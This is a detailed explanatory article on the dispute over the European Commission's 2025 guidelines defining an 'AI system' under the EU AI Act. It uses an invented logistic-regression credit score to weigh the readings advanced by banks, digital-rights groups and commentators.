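# The dispute over the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an "AI system"

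## How the AI Act defines an AI system, with credit scoring as a borderline example

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1), which lobbyists and lawmakers were already disputing when the law was a draft. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret the definition. The guidelines appear to exclude some simple statistical methods, including logistic regression, which banks commonly use to score borrowers. Digital-rights groups had asked the Commission to include simple systems in the definition, while banks and insurers had asked for the exclusion and later defended it.

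### What depends on the definition

The Act classifies AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans some practices outright, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems under strict duties. Transparency duties apply to a third group, which includes chatbots and tools that make deepfakes, to protect the people who encounter them. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own chapter and definition and are not part of this dispute.

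Most software that counts as an AI system falls into none of these groups. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements. That is slightly overstated, because Article 4 requires everyone who provides or professionally uses an AI system to attend to their staff's understanding of AI. An amending law of July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), softened that duty from ensuring AI literacy to supporting its development.

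The AI Act's bans, high-risk duties and transparency duties do not apply to software outside the definition, whatever harm its use may cause. According to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, the maximum fines are 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3% for breaches of the high-risk or transparency rules.

### Seven elements, one of which does most of the work

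The definition is a single long sentence. Broken up, the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* contains these elements:

1. The system is machine-based.
2. Its makers designed it "to operate with varying levels of autonomy".
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may go on learning while in use.
4. It has objectives, explicit or implicit.
5. It infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs.
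6. Those outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

The July 2026 amendment changed several neighbouring definitions but not the definition of "AI system", as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Most of these elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers any computer, and the European Commission interprets it to include quantum and biological ones. Adaptiveness is optional because of the word "may", so a system whose behaviour doesn't change after release can still be an AI system. In *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act*, a short guide for data protection officers, Bellon, Capel and colleagues (2025) therefore treat adaptiveness as an indicator and the other six elements as essential.

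The autonomy requirement is easy to meet because the Act requires only some degree of independence from human involvement. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a system whose user types in every input by hand, which still meets the requirement if it produces an output that no person has manually controlled or exactly specified. Only a system under full manual control fails. Of the remaining elements, objectives may be implicit, a prediction alone counts as an output, and "virtual environments" include data flows. A tax calculator that takes in a salary and returns the amount due comes close to meeting every element discussed so far.

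That leaves inference, which the European Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". In everyday computing, the word means running a finished model on data to get an answer. By that meaning alone, the tax calculator infers too. But under the Act, the word also covers the capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. The Commission links the first meaning mainly to using a system and the second mainly to building it, and it reads the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase. This reading is sensible, since the word "how" would otherwise add nothing. Oddly, though, whether a program is an AI system then depends partly on how somebody made it, and watching it run may not be enough to tell.

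### Recital 12

The second meaning of inference comes from Recital 12, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but a recital cannot override an article. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 12* describes both what counts as an AI system and what does not.

Two families of techniques that "enable inference while building an AI system" fall on the AI side. Machine learning approaches learn from data how to achieve an objective. The European Commission gives the example of a spam filter, which learns the patterns that separate spam from other emails using examples that people have labeled. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches use an engine to draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have written down, as early expert systems for medical diagnosis did.

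The recital distinguishes AI systems from "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" and from systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It connects the two groups in one sentence: an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling".

The Data Protection Report describes this distinction as contradictory, because expert systems fall within the definition but also run on rules that humans defined. The two passages may be consistent if "execute" is the deciding word. The definition would then exclude a program that carries out written instructions one after another, but include one that combines encoded rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down. However, the recital does not state this explicitly, and a lawyer could describe a long enough chain of if-then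 statements either way.

"Basic data processing" is no easier to interpret. The Act does not define it, but only contrasts it with "learning, reasoning or modelling", and because of the "or", any one of the three seems to be enough to take a system beyond basic data processing. The recital also sets no minimum for complexity, novelty or quantity of data. A statistician would readily call fitting a two-factor formula to data "modelling". Someone who stresses the words "simpler traditional software" would reply that lawmakers meant to exclude exactly this kind of decades-old statistical technique.

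### How the wording changed

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 left less room for this argument because it plainly covered logistic regression. It defined AI as software developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex, which included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "statistical approaches".

Negotiators dropped the annex. *Scope*, a chapter of an online book on the EU rules that apply to AI, describes an intermediate version whose definition mentioned only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. That version's recitals still treated statistical techniques as covered and gave logistic regression as an example. The final Act omits that example too. Its definition is almost word for word the one adopted in November 2023 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly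 wealthy countries. Recital 12 calls for close alignment with international organisations working on AI.

Supporters of an exclusion can point out that the statistical heading disappeared while the other two remained in Recital 12. But dropping the heading did not have to mean dropping the method, since the drafters kept the method in the intermediate version after removing the heading. The history therefore gives weak support to either side. If anything, it leans towards coverage, because lawmakers who wanted logistic regression out had seen it named and did not write an exclusion.

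### A credit score worked through

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a handful of weighted factors. Take an invented lender that wants to know how likely an applicant is to default, meaning to stop repaying. It looks at the applicant's debt ratio (the share of income that already goes on debt) and the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year:

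z = −3 + 4 × debt ratio + 0.8 × missed payments

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The first line adds up points to give a total, z, which can be any number, negative or positive. The second line, where e is the constant 2.718..., converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. A z of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 and one missed payment has z = −3 + 2 + 0.8 = −0.2, so p is about 0.45. With two missed payments, z rises to 0.6 and p to about 0.65. If the lender rejects everyone with p above 0.5, the second missed payment leads to a rejection. Each further missed payment multiplies the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

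The weights −3, 4 and 0.8 normally come from the records of past borrowers. An analyst collects, say, several thousand of them, each with a debt ratio, a count of missed payments and a note of whether the person defaulted. A computer then looks for the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Each borrower who defaulted contributes p, each borrower who repaid contributes 1 − p, and the product of all these contributions is the likelihood:

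L = ∏ pᵢ^(yᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ), where yᵢ is 1 if borrower i defaulted and 0 if not

Because no formula gives the best weights in one step, the computer starts from a guess, compares the predictions with what happened, adjusts the weights and repeats until L stops rising. Raising the weight on missed payments improves the predictions for defaulters who had missed payments but worsens them for people who had missed payments but repaid. The fitted value, 0.8 in this example, is where the two effects balance. The analyst chooses the factors and the shape of the formula, and the data determine the weights.

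Article 3(29) of the Act defines training data as data used for training an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". That phrase fits this procedure well, since the three weights are learnable parameters in the ordinary technical sense. But it cannot settle whether the credit-scoring model is an AI system, because the definition applies only if what is being trained is already one.

Now change how the lender gets its numbers. In one variant a committee of credit officers settles on −3, 4 and 0.8 from experience, without fitting anything. In another, a program ignores the applicant altogether: it takes the share of past borrowers who defaulted, say 6%, and returns that figure every time. (This is what remains of a logistic regression after the analyst removes both factors and fits only the constant, which comes out at about −2.75.) For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5, the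 three programs give these probabilities of default:

| Program | Where its numbers come from | One missed payment | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted score | Past borrowers' records | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Committee score | Credit officers' judgement | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Average-rate program | Past borrowers' records | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The fitted score and the committee score give the same result for every possible applicant. Someone refused a loan could not tell which one the lender had used, and any unfairness to a group would be the same under both. Yet under Recital 12 the committee score looks like rules "defined solely by natural persons", while the fitted score looks like it was learned from data. Even for the committee score, "solely" may no longer apply if the officers glanced at a table of past defaults before choosing 0.8. The average-rate program derives its one number from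 data but does not use the applicant's details, so it is hard to see what it infers "from the input it receives".

### What a lender must do, and what it escapes

The Act's list of high-risk uses, *Annex III*, includes credit scoring. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to judge whether a person is creditworthy or to give that person a credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example very close to the invented lender's, in which a numerical score based on payment behaviour and income supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. The system stays on the list even if a human makes the final decision. The draft excludes systems that assess only companies and those intended solely for credit the Commission considers non-essential, such as travel loans.

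The Act has a general exemption from high-risk status for listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but credit scoring does not qualify. Under Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and estimating whether a named person will repay is profiling. Ordinary credit scoring is not, however, the "social scoring" that the Act bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover scores based on relevant financial data, provided they do not lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

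A lender that builds its own credit score and uses it under its own name is both a "provider" (the Act's word for the maker of a system) and a "deployer" (its professional user). It will have the duties of both once the rules apply to credit scoring, on 2 December 2027 according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). As a provider, it must manage the system's risks and, before first use, put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. It must also keep logs, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system, according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the Act's list.

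The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's online text of *Article 26*. The lender must:

- assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it;
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the authorities if it may present a risk;
- keep the logs for at least six months;
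- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system in decisions about them.

Banks get some relief. Where EU financial law already regulates their internal governance, complying with that law counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty.

Before first using the system, the lender must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. This duty falls mainly on public bodies, but *Article 27*, as published online by the European Commission, explicitly extends it to credit scoring and to life and health insurance. The lender must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they risk and how they can complain, and send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

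If the score is not an AI system, the Act does not require the lender to have a conformity assessment, registration or rights assessment, or to notify applicants, and the lender faces no fine for leaving these out. The Act does leave data protection and consumer protection law in place. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data that evaluates things like a person's economic situation or reliability, so a score can count as profiling whether a computer or people chose its weights.

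## What each side asked for before publication, November 2024 to February 2025

In late 2024 lenders could not be sure whether the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply to a credit score fitted to data. The Act obliges the Commission to write guidelines on the definition of an AI system. On 13 November the Commission's AI Office, which oversees how the Act works in practice, opened a four-week consultation to prepare them.

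### The consultation and its replies

According to the European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on AI Act prohibitions and AI system definition* (2024), the Commission invited AI providers, other businesses, national authorities, academics and civil society to respond to its consultation. Lawmakers had already settled the legal concepts, so the Commission asked for practical examples and for points that needed explaining. It did not publish a draft for comment.

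Most of the form dealt with the Act's bans, and only two numbered questions concerned the definition. In Question 1, the European Commission (2024) asked respondents to rate from 1 to 10 how much each of the definition's seven elements needed clarifying, and to explain their ratings in up to 1,500 characters. In Question 2, it asked for examples of software that falls outside the definition, with reasons. It introduced this question by noting that statistical methods "such as logistic regression" had raised questions about what should be out of scope.

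The Commission also called inference a "key distinguishing characteristic" of AI systems and wrote that autonomy, objectives and adaptiveness are "not decisive" for telling AI from other software. This went against the banks' case, which relied heavily on autonomy and adaptiveness.

Nearly 400 replies arrived by the deadline of 11 December. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed them for the Commission in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025). Industry organisations, AI providers and deployers sent 47.2% of the replies, civil society organisations 14.1%, academics 10.7%, public authorities 8.1% and citizens 5.74% (about 22 replies). The Maltese data protection regulator (IDPC) calls the industry share a majority in *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), but it was slightly under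 half.

Respondents agreed most about which parts of the definition were unclear. For inference, 142 respondents gave the top rating of 10 and only 32 gave the lowest. For "machine-based", 125 gave the lowest rating. Autonomy was also a concern, and 205 respondents, more than 61%, rated it 8 or higher.

In the written answers, many respondents wanted linear and logistic regression excluded, arguing that these models are deterministic, have fixed parameters and don't learn after deployment. Others proposed excluding tax software, spreadsheet macros and database systems. But several warned that developers would relabel AI systems as traditional software to avoid the rules. The answers are a poor guide to how opinion was divided, because CEPS does not count how many respondents took each view and Question 2 invited suggestions for exclusions.

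CEPS recommended a complexity threshold, under which only models with "significant complexity and learning capabilities" would count as AI. It also recommended considering a system's effect on society as well as its technique. These recommendations conflict in consumer credit, where the hypothetical lender's two-factor score decides who gets a loan but would fall below almost any complexity threshold. The Act contains no such threshold. CEPS's analysis came out in May 2025, three months after the guidelines, too late for outsiders to use in the debate before publication.

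The Dutch interior ministry answered the European Commission's questionnaire on behalf of the country's ministries, municipalities, provinces and water authorities. Its examples of what the definition should exclude were programs that follow fixed steps and systems whose rules only humans have defined. It added that these rules contain no probabilistic weights, such as those in a logistic regression or in a machine-learning model embedded as if-then rules.

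The ministry asked the Commission to explain when algorithms that learn from data go beyond basic data processing, but it stopped short of calling logistic regression AI. It also seems to have been undecided about weights that experts choose, like those in the committee score. In one answer it kept them out of its "traditional rule-based" category, and in another it asked whether they make a system AI. The banks described a fitted formula as ordinary rule-following, but the ministry plainly did not regard it that way.

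### The banks' case

The financial sector began campaigning before the Act was final. In January 2024, a month after lawmakers reached a political agreement, seven associations of banks, consumer lenders, leasing companies, fintech firms and credit bureaus published *Understanding Credit Scoring* (European Banking Federation, 2024). They argued that logistic regression and decision trees follow predetermined rules within parameters that programmers set, and that anyone can audit the results, whereas AI keeps learning and is often a black box. They added that lenders had used these methods under supervision for decades and that the European Central Bank did not consider them risky when humans oversee them.

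The European Parliament had drafted a recital saying that simpler techniques such as decision trees might also create legal gaps for the Act to address, "in particular" when developers combine them with machine learning. The associations proposed adding linear and logistic regression to the list and replacing "in particular" with "only", which would have left out a regression that a bank uses on its own. Recital 12 contains neither version.

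The financial sector tried again in the consultation, now that the Act's wording was final. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents wholesale banks, argued in its *AI Act consultation definition of AI system and prohibited practices* (2024) that regression and decision trees fall under Recital 12's "basic data processing". It wrote that people choose the inputs and assumptions, the same input always gives the same output, the mathematics is easy to understand, and the model stays fixed after training.

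Most of these reasons would exclude far more than credit scores. A neural network with frozen weights can also return the same output for the same input, and people choose its design and training data too. A model that stays fixed can still be an AI system, because the definition makes adaptiveness optional. AFME seems to have seen this difficulty, since it asked the Commission to replace "may" with "does" in "may exhibit adaptiveness", but guidelines cannot rewrite a law. AFME's description also weakens its argument about inference, because it acknowledges that somebody trains the model on data.

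The point about transparency is stronger, but it concerns how much regulation a credit score needs, not whether the scoring system meets the definition of an AI system. The same is true of the central bank's reported view of the risk. Neither transparency nor risk appears in the definition.

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms, asked for a much wider exclusion. According to its summary of its reply (IIF, 2024), it wanted to exclude linear regression, deterministic models and even supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Excluding supervised learning would exempt even the spam filter the Commission uses as an example, and would contradict Recital 12, which expressly mentions machine learning.

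In a paper written after the guidelines came out, the Association of German Banks concedes that linear and logistic regressions have "a very limited capacity to 'learn'", rather than claiming, as other bank lobbies have, that regression is rule-based. It relies instead on their results being reproducible and involving no black box. This position is easier to defend factually but harder to reconcile with Recital 12, which mentions learning without specifying how much is required.

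The banks appeared to be losing by 5 December 2024. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024), published that day by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the Commission had told representatives of EU countries that it considered these techniques AI. This is a journalist's account of a meeting, not a published position, but it fits the questionnaire, in which the Commission had already called autonomy and adaptiveness "not decisive".

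The guidelines published two months later favoured the banks' position. Leaseurope, the European leasing association and one of the seven signatories of January 2024, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 7 October 2025, that it and other financial firms and associations had "successfully contributed to shifting the Commission's position toward a narrower interpretation". Leaseurope's account names no meeting, document or official, and trade associations have an interest in telling members that their work paid off.

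The order of events is consistent with Leaseurope's claim. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, noted on the day of publication that banks in particular had requested the exclusion. But this does not prove that the requests led to the exclusion, and the public evidence does not show what changed the Commission's mind.

### The joint statement

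The digital-rights side made its best-known intervention in January 2025, after the consultation had closed. Four academics and 23 organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International, issued EDRi's joint statement *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*. Most of their demands concerned the bans, but the first was that the Commission confirm that the definition covers comparatively simple systems. They argued that regulation "must focus on potential harm, not just technical methods".

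They also objected to the consultation itself, including its short deadline and character limits. They complained that Question 2 asked only for examples of systems to exclude, so respondents could help narrow the definition but not widen it. This description of Question 2 is accurate, although supporters of a broad definition could argue for it under Question 1. The Commission never asked for examples of simple systems that should stay in.

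The signatories' main practical worry was that a developer could turn an AI system into a rule-based one, with the same function and the same risks, and so escape the Act. The invented lender's fitted score shows how little work this might take. The lender rejects anyone whose z is above zero. Rearranging the formula turns that into a limit on the debt ratio for each number of missed payments:

| Missed payments in the past year | Reject if the debt ratio is |
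|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.75 |
| 1 | above 0.55 |
| 2 | above 0.35 |
| 3 | above 0.15 |
| 4 or more | anything at all |

A program with these five if-then rules makes the same lending decisions as the fitted score, although it contains no weights and calculates no probability.

In principle, the manoeuvre should fail, because Recital 12 excludes rules "defined solely by natural persons", but these limits come from the records of past borrowers. The Dutch government had taken the same position on machine-learning models embedded as if-then rules. The loophole is mostly a problem of proof, because an inspector who sees only the five rules cannot tell where they came from. A lender could round the numbers, have a committee approve them and say that people had set them.

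One signatory, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), had made a similar argument about more complex systems during the consultation. Its *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024) cites TREPAN, a method that queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree to imitate it. ECNL calls the tree "functionally equivalent", which is too strong because such a tree usually only approximates the network, though a close approximation could still treat people in much the same way.

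ECNL proposed that the Commission presume all algorithmic and predictive systems to be in scope unless someone proves otherwise in a particular case. This would deal with the problem of proof, because the lender would have to show where its rules came from. However, the Act contains no such presumption, and non-binding guidelines could hardly create one. The advocacy group CAIDP Europe went further and proposed a new definition that drops the word "infers" and covers systems with no autonomy. Like AFME's request to replace "may" with "does", this was in effect a request to amend the law.

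The joint statement demands coverage of both simple models that learn from data and software that only executes rules written by people. Covering the simple models is compatible with Recital 12, so the signatories had at least as good a textual argument on logistic regression as the banks. But Recital 12 appears to exclude the rule-based software, however much harm it does.

### What SyRI was

The signatories' one example of a harmful simple system was SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which Dutch authorities used to look for fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies pooled their files on the residents of a neighbourhood, drawing on up to 17 categories of data. According to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*, an agency merged and encrypted the files, checked them against a risk model, and decrypted only the records that the system flagged. The social affairs ministry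 then wrote "risk reports" on the people concerned. Officials could keep a report for two years, and the law did not require them to tell the person.

Civil society groups sued, and in 2020 The Hague District Court held (*ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878*) that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights because it did not make the system's use transparent and verifiable enough.

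The government had told the judges that SyRI compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree" and was not self-learning. It said that each risk indicator earned points, with more points for less likely indicators, and that a total below a preset cut-off produced no hit. The judges accepted as a working assumption that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time, although the legislation allowed both. The government refused to disclose the model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour, so neither the judges nor anyone else outside the government could verify how the decision tree came about or what steps it contained.

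That missing fact could decide whether the AI Act would cover such a system. SyRI was a set of human-defined rules if officials chose the indicators and points from experience, but a simple learned model if somebody fitted the points to past fraud cases. The link between points and probability suggests some use of data, but calculating how often something occurs may only be basic data processing. SyRI is good evidence that a system can look simple and still intrude seriously on private life, but weak evidence for any particular reading of the definition, since either reading might exclude it.

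The signatories also wrote that SyRI had "devastating consequences" for people's rights and lives. The Hague District Court saw a risk of biased links, for example to an immigration background, and noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, but it did not find that SyRI had harmed particular people. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that municipalities requested five projects in the first five years and the authorities carried out two. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* found that these had detected no new fraud.

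The words "devastating consequences" better describe a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused more than 20,000 parents, many from immigrant backgrounds, of fraud and stopped their benefits.

### The delay

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, before the Commission had published its guidelines. On 5 February, *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over whether the Act should cover logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. If both MLex reports are right, the view the Commission had given EU governments before Christmas no longer had the support of all its departments.

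The European Commission published the guidelines on 6 February, the day after the dispute was reported. In them, it says it took into account the public consultation and the views of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives.

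## What the guidelines exclude and how each side read them

The guidelines mention logistic regression once, in a sentence in paragraph 42 that can be read in two ways. In the surrounding passage (paragraphs 40 to 51), the European Commission describes software that falls outside the definition. It begins with Recital 12's exclusion of rules "defined solely by natural persons". It then adds a category not in the recital, systems that can infer but only "in a narrow manner". The Commission writes that these may fall outside the definition because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

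### Four kinds of excluded software

Mathematical optimisation means searching for the numbers that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. The invented lender's computer does this when it looks for the weights that maximise L. In paragraphs 42 to 45, the Commission excludes systems that improve optimisation because it thinks that, although they can infer, they do not go beyond basic data processing. In one of its examples, weather forecasters use machine learning to approximate the physics of clouds and turbulence, so that a forecast takes less computing. In another, a satellite operator uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, with results similar to those of established methods.

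The Commission excludes basic data processing, which follows explicit instructions that people wrote in advance, because it involves no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life. Examples include a database query for all customers who bought a certain product last month and a sales dashboard that shows totals and trends but does not recommend what to promote. Paragraph 47 extends the exclusion to software intended solely for describing data or testing hypotheses. A researcher who fits the lender's formula only to find out whether missed payments correlate with default therefore seems to be outside the Act on any reading. The dispute is about using the fitted weights to score an applicant.

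Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission excludes them because they apply predefined rules and do not learn from data, and it gives a traditional chess program as an example.

Simple prediction systems are those whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission mentions a program that always predicts a share's historical average price and another that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. It concedes that such systems may technically count as machine learning, but excludes them because of their performance.

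### The disputed sentence

In paragraph 42 the Commission excludes systems that improve optimisation and those that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read literally, this wording covers systems that speed up regression, not regression itself. Suppose the lender's computer normally needs 50 rounds of adjustment to find the credit score's weights, and a machine learning tool suggests a starting guess that cuts this to five. The exclusion would cover the tool, but the score would have the same weights as before, and the lender would still have to ask whether the score is an AI system.

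Villalobos-Quesada considers this the more likely meaning in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, a 2026 workshop paper about a logistic regression that estimates the risk of rheumatic disease. The surrounding text supports this reading. The heading refers to systems "for improving" optimisation, and the weather and satellite examples both involve computational aids. The Commission explains in paragraph 45 that these systems' self-adjustments are aimed at improving computing performance rather than at "permitting adjustments of their decision making models in an intelligent way". A credit score is much closer to a decision-making model than to an aid for faster computing.

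Two other passages support the same reading. The lender's use of its records of past borrowers matches the Commission's description of supervised learning, and the spam filter the Commission gives as an example can be a logistic regression on the words in an email. The guidelines also describe basic data processing as involving no modelling at any stage, so a formula that a computer fitted to data is hard to place in that category.

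The case for excluding regression itself starts with the next two sentences of paragraph 42. The Commission writes that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use could be a sign of this. Regression has been used for many years, while machine learning shortcuts for weather forecasting are fairly new. The guidelines elsewhere associate AI with handling complex relationships in data, which a two-factor formula hardly does.

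The history also favours this meaning. The consultation form had named logistic regression, and Commission departments were reportedly still arguing about it the day before publication. It would be odd to settle that argument with a rule about tools for speeding up regression, which nobody had disputed. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, adds that regression models generally don't involve speeding up or approximating optimisation, so the sentence, read literally, would cover little.

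On balance, the wording is better read as excluding only the tools, but the circumstances suggest that the Commission meant to exclude regression. The sentence could be the result of a late compromise between departments, although no public document shows how the Commission arrived at it.

### The credit score under both readings

The choice of reading changes the result for the fitted score and for the table of five if-then rules that reproduces its decisions, but not for the committee score or the average-rate program.

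| Program | If the exclusion covers regression itself | If it covers only optimisation tools |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted score | Outside the Act | AI system |
| Five rules taken from the fitted score | Probably outside | Probably an AI system |
| Committee score | Outside | Outside |
| Average-rate program | Outside | Outside |

The committee score uses fixed rules that people wrote, and the average-rate program is almost identical to the Commission's examples of simple prediction. The five rules look like basic data processing if one sees only the finished program. But the Commission's condition applies to every stage of a system's life, and a computer fitted a model to data on past borrowers before anyone wrote the rules down. If the exclusion covers only tools, this addresses the digital-rights groups' worry about converting AI into rules, at least in principle, though proving how the rules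 were made remains a problem.

Real credit scores are often less simple than the invented one. Poretschkin grades systems by how far data shape them:

- At Level 0, people fix everything.
- At Level 1, data set the weights in a formula that people chose, as in plain logistic regression.
- At Level 2, data also select among options, such as which factors to include.
- At Level 3, data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
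- At Level 4, which includes deep neural networks, the system also learns its own way of representing the data.

If paragraph 42 excludes regression, Level 1 is outside the Act, Level 3 is inside and Level 2 is uncertain. Otherwise the Act may apply from Level 1 upwards.

To test this, Poretschkin built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression to set the final points. For one scorecard, an algorithm divided each factor into bands, such as income brackets, and then picked the most useful factors. For the other, people did both steps by hand. Poretschkin places the automated scorecard at Level 3 and the manual one at Level 1. A bank that automates the banding therefore cannot safely rely on paragraph 42, even if the paragraph excludes regression.

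Yet the two scorecards hardly differ in what they do. For earlier payments that were 30 to 59 days late, both use the same three bands:

| Late payments | Automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 8 points |
| One | −13 points | −14 points |
| Two or more | −28 points | −29 points |

The scorecards are also almost equally accurate overall. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, each scorecard ranks the pair correctly about 85% of the time.

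Poretschkin treats the hand-made bands as Level 0, which is open to question. The people who made them used tables of default rates and tried to maximise a measure of predictive power, so the bands are far from being rules "solely" defined by humans.

The near-tie also exposes a problem with the Commission's performance test, because the result depends on what counts as a "basic statistical learning rule". If the manual scorecard counts, a basic rule can achieve the automated scorecard's performance, and both fall outside the Act. If only averages count, the test excludes neither. The Commission's examples suggest that it meant averages, but Villalobos-Quesada points out that it does not define the performance threshold.

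In March 2025, the consultancy Advisense used a different test in *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models*. It advised banks that a logistic regression with hand-picked variables and fixed coefficients is probably not AI, while one that selects its variables automatically or periodically recalibrates its coefficients may be. The point about selecting variables resembles Poretschkin's Level 2, but the one about recalibration is weaker, because recalibrating the coefficients repeats the procedure that first set them. Advisense also reasoned that plain regression lacks adaptability, but the Act does not require an AI system to be adaptable.

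### The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' objections

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, responded the day after publication. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it argued that paragraph 42 concerns regression only in the context of improving optimisation, and that regression otherwise remains in scope. It relied on paragraph 45 and the example of deciding who is eligible for public benefits, another high-risk use. It wrote that using logistic regression for this would involve adjusting a decision-making model.

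ICCL is probably right about what the wording covers, but paragraph 45 is weaker evidence than ICCL claims. In it, the Commission explains why it may exclude certain self-adjusting systems, but does not say that all other systems are in scope. A score with fixed weights makes no adjustments in use, so ICCL's argument works only if "adjustments" includes the original fitting. ICCL also left out the words "in an intelligent way", and a bank could reply that fitting three weights does not meet that description.

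Its second objection is stronger. Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing, but in paragraph 42 the Commission describes models that can infer yet do not go beyond such processing. Poretschkin noticed the same conflict.

Article 3(1) requires only that a system "infers", and the Commission itself treats inference as what separates AI from other software. This weakens a possible reply from the Commission, that inference comes in degrees and the recital describes only the kind found in AI systems. The conflict remains even if paragraph 42 is limited to optimisation tools, because the Commission expressly includes tools that use machine learning, and these also learn from data.

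ICCL also called it "bizarre" to treat many years of use as a sign that a system is not AI. The law firm blog Data Protection Report suggests the guidelines may do this because lawmakers were mainly worried about new technologies whose risks nobody fully understands yet. Recital 12 gives age some relevance by contrasting AI with "simpler traditional software", but it distinguishes the two by their capacity to infer, which a method does not lose by becoming familiar.

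The Commission also applies the test inconsistently. In paragraph 39 it counts "early generation expert systems" for medical diagnosis as AI, although they are old by computing standards.

A footnote to the same sentence further weakens the case for the test. The Commission notes there that the Act has a separate transitional rule for systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the date then planned for the high-risk duties. Under that rule, as the Data Protection Report explains, an existing high-risk system would stay free of those duties until someone substantially modified it, unless a public authority used it. The rule already protected a bank's existing scorecard, but the test in paragraph 42 would also favour a new one built with an old method.

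ICCL rejected the performance test as another "excuse", and this objection is hard to dispute. The definition requires a system to generate outputs, whatever their quality. A crude predictor that decides who gets a loan may be more worrying than an accurate one.

### Chess programs and expert systems

The Commission treats minimax inconsistently, as it does regression. Minimax, which the Commission's chess example uses, chooses a move by assuming that the opponent will make the best reply. Suppose that after move A the opponent can reach a position worth either +3 or −5 to the program, and after move B a position worth either +1 or 0. The program values each move by its worst outcome, −5 for A and 0 for B, so it plays B. It calculates the value of each position with a formula that people wrote.

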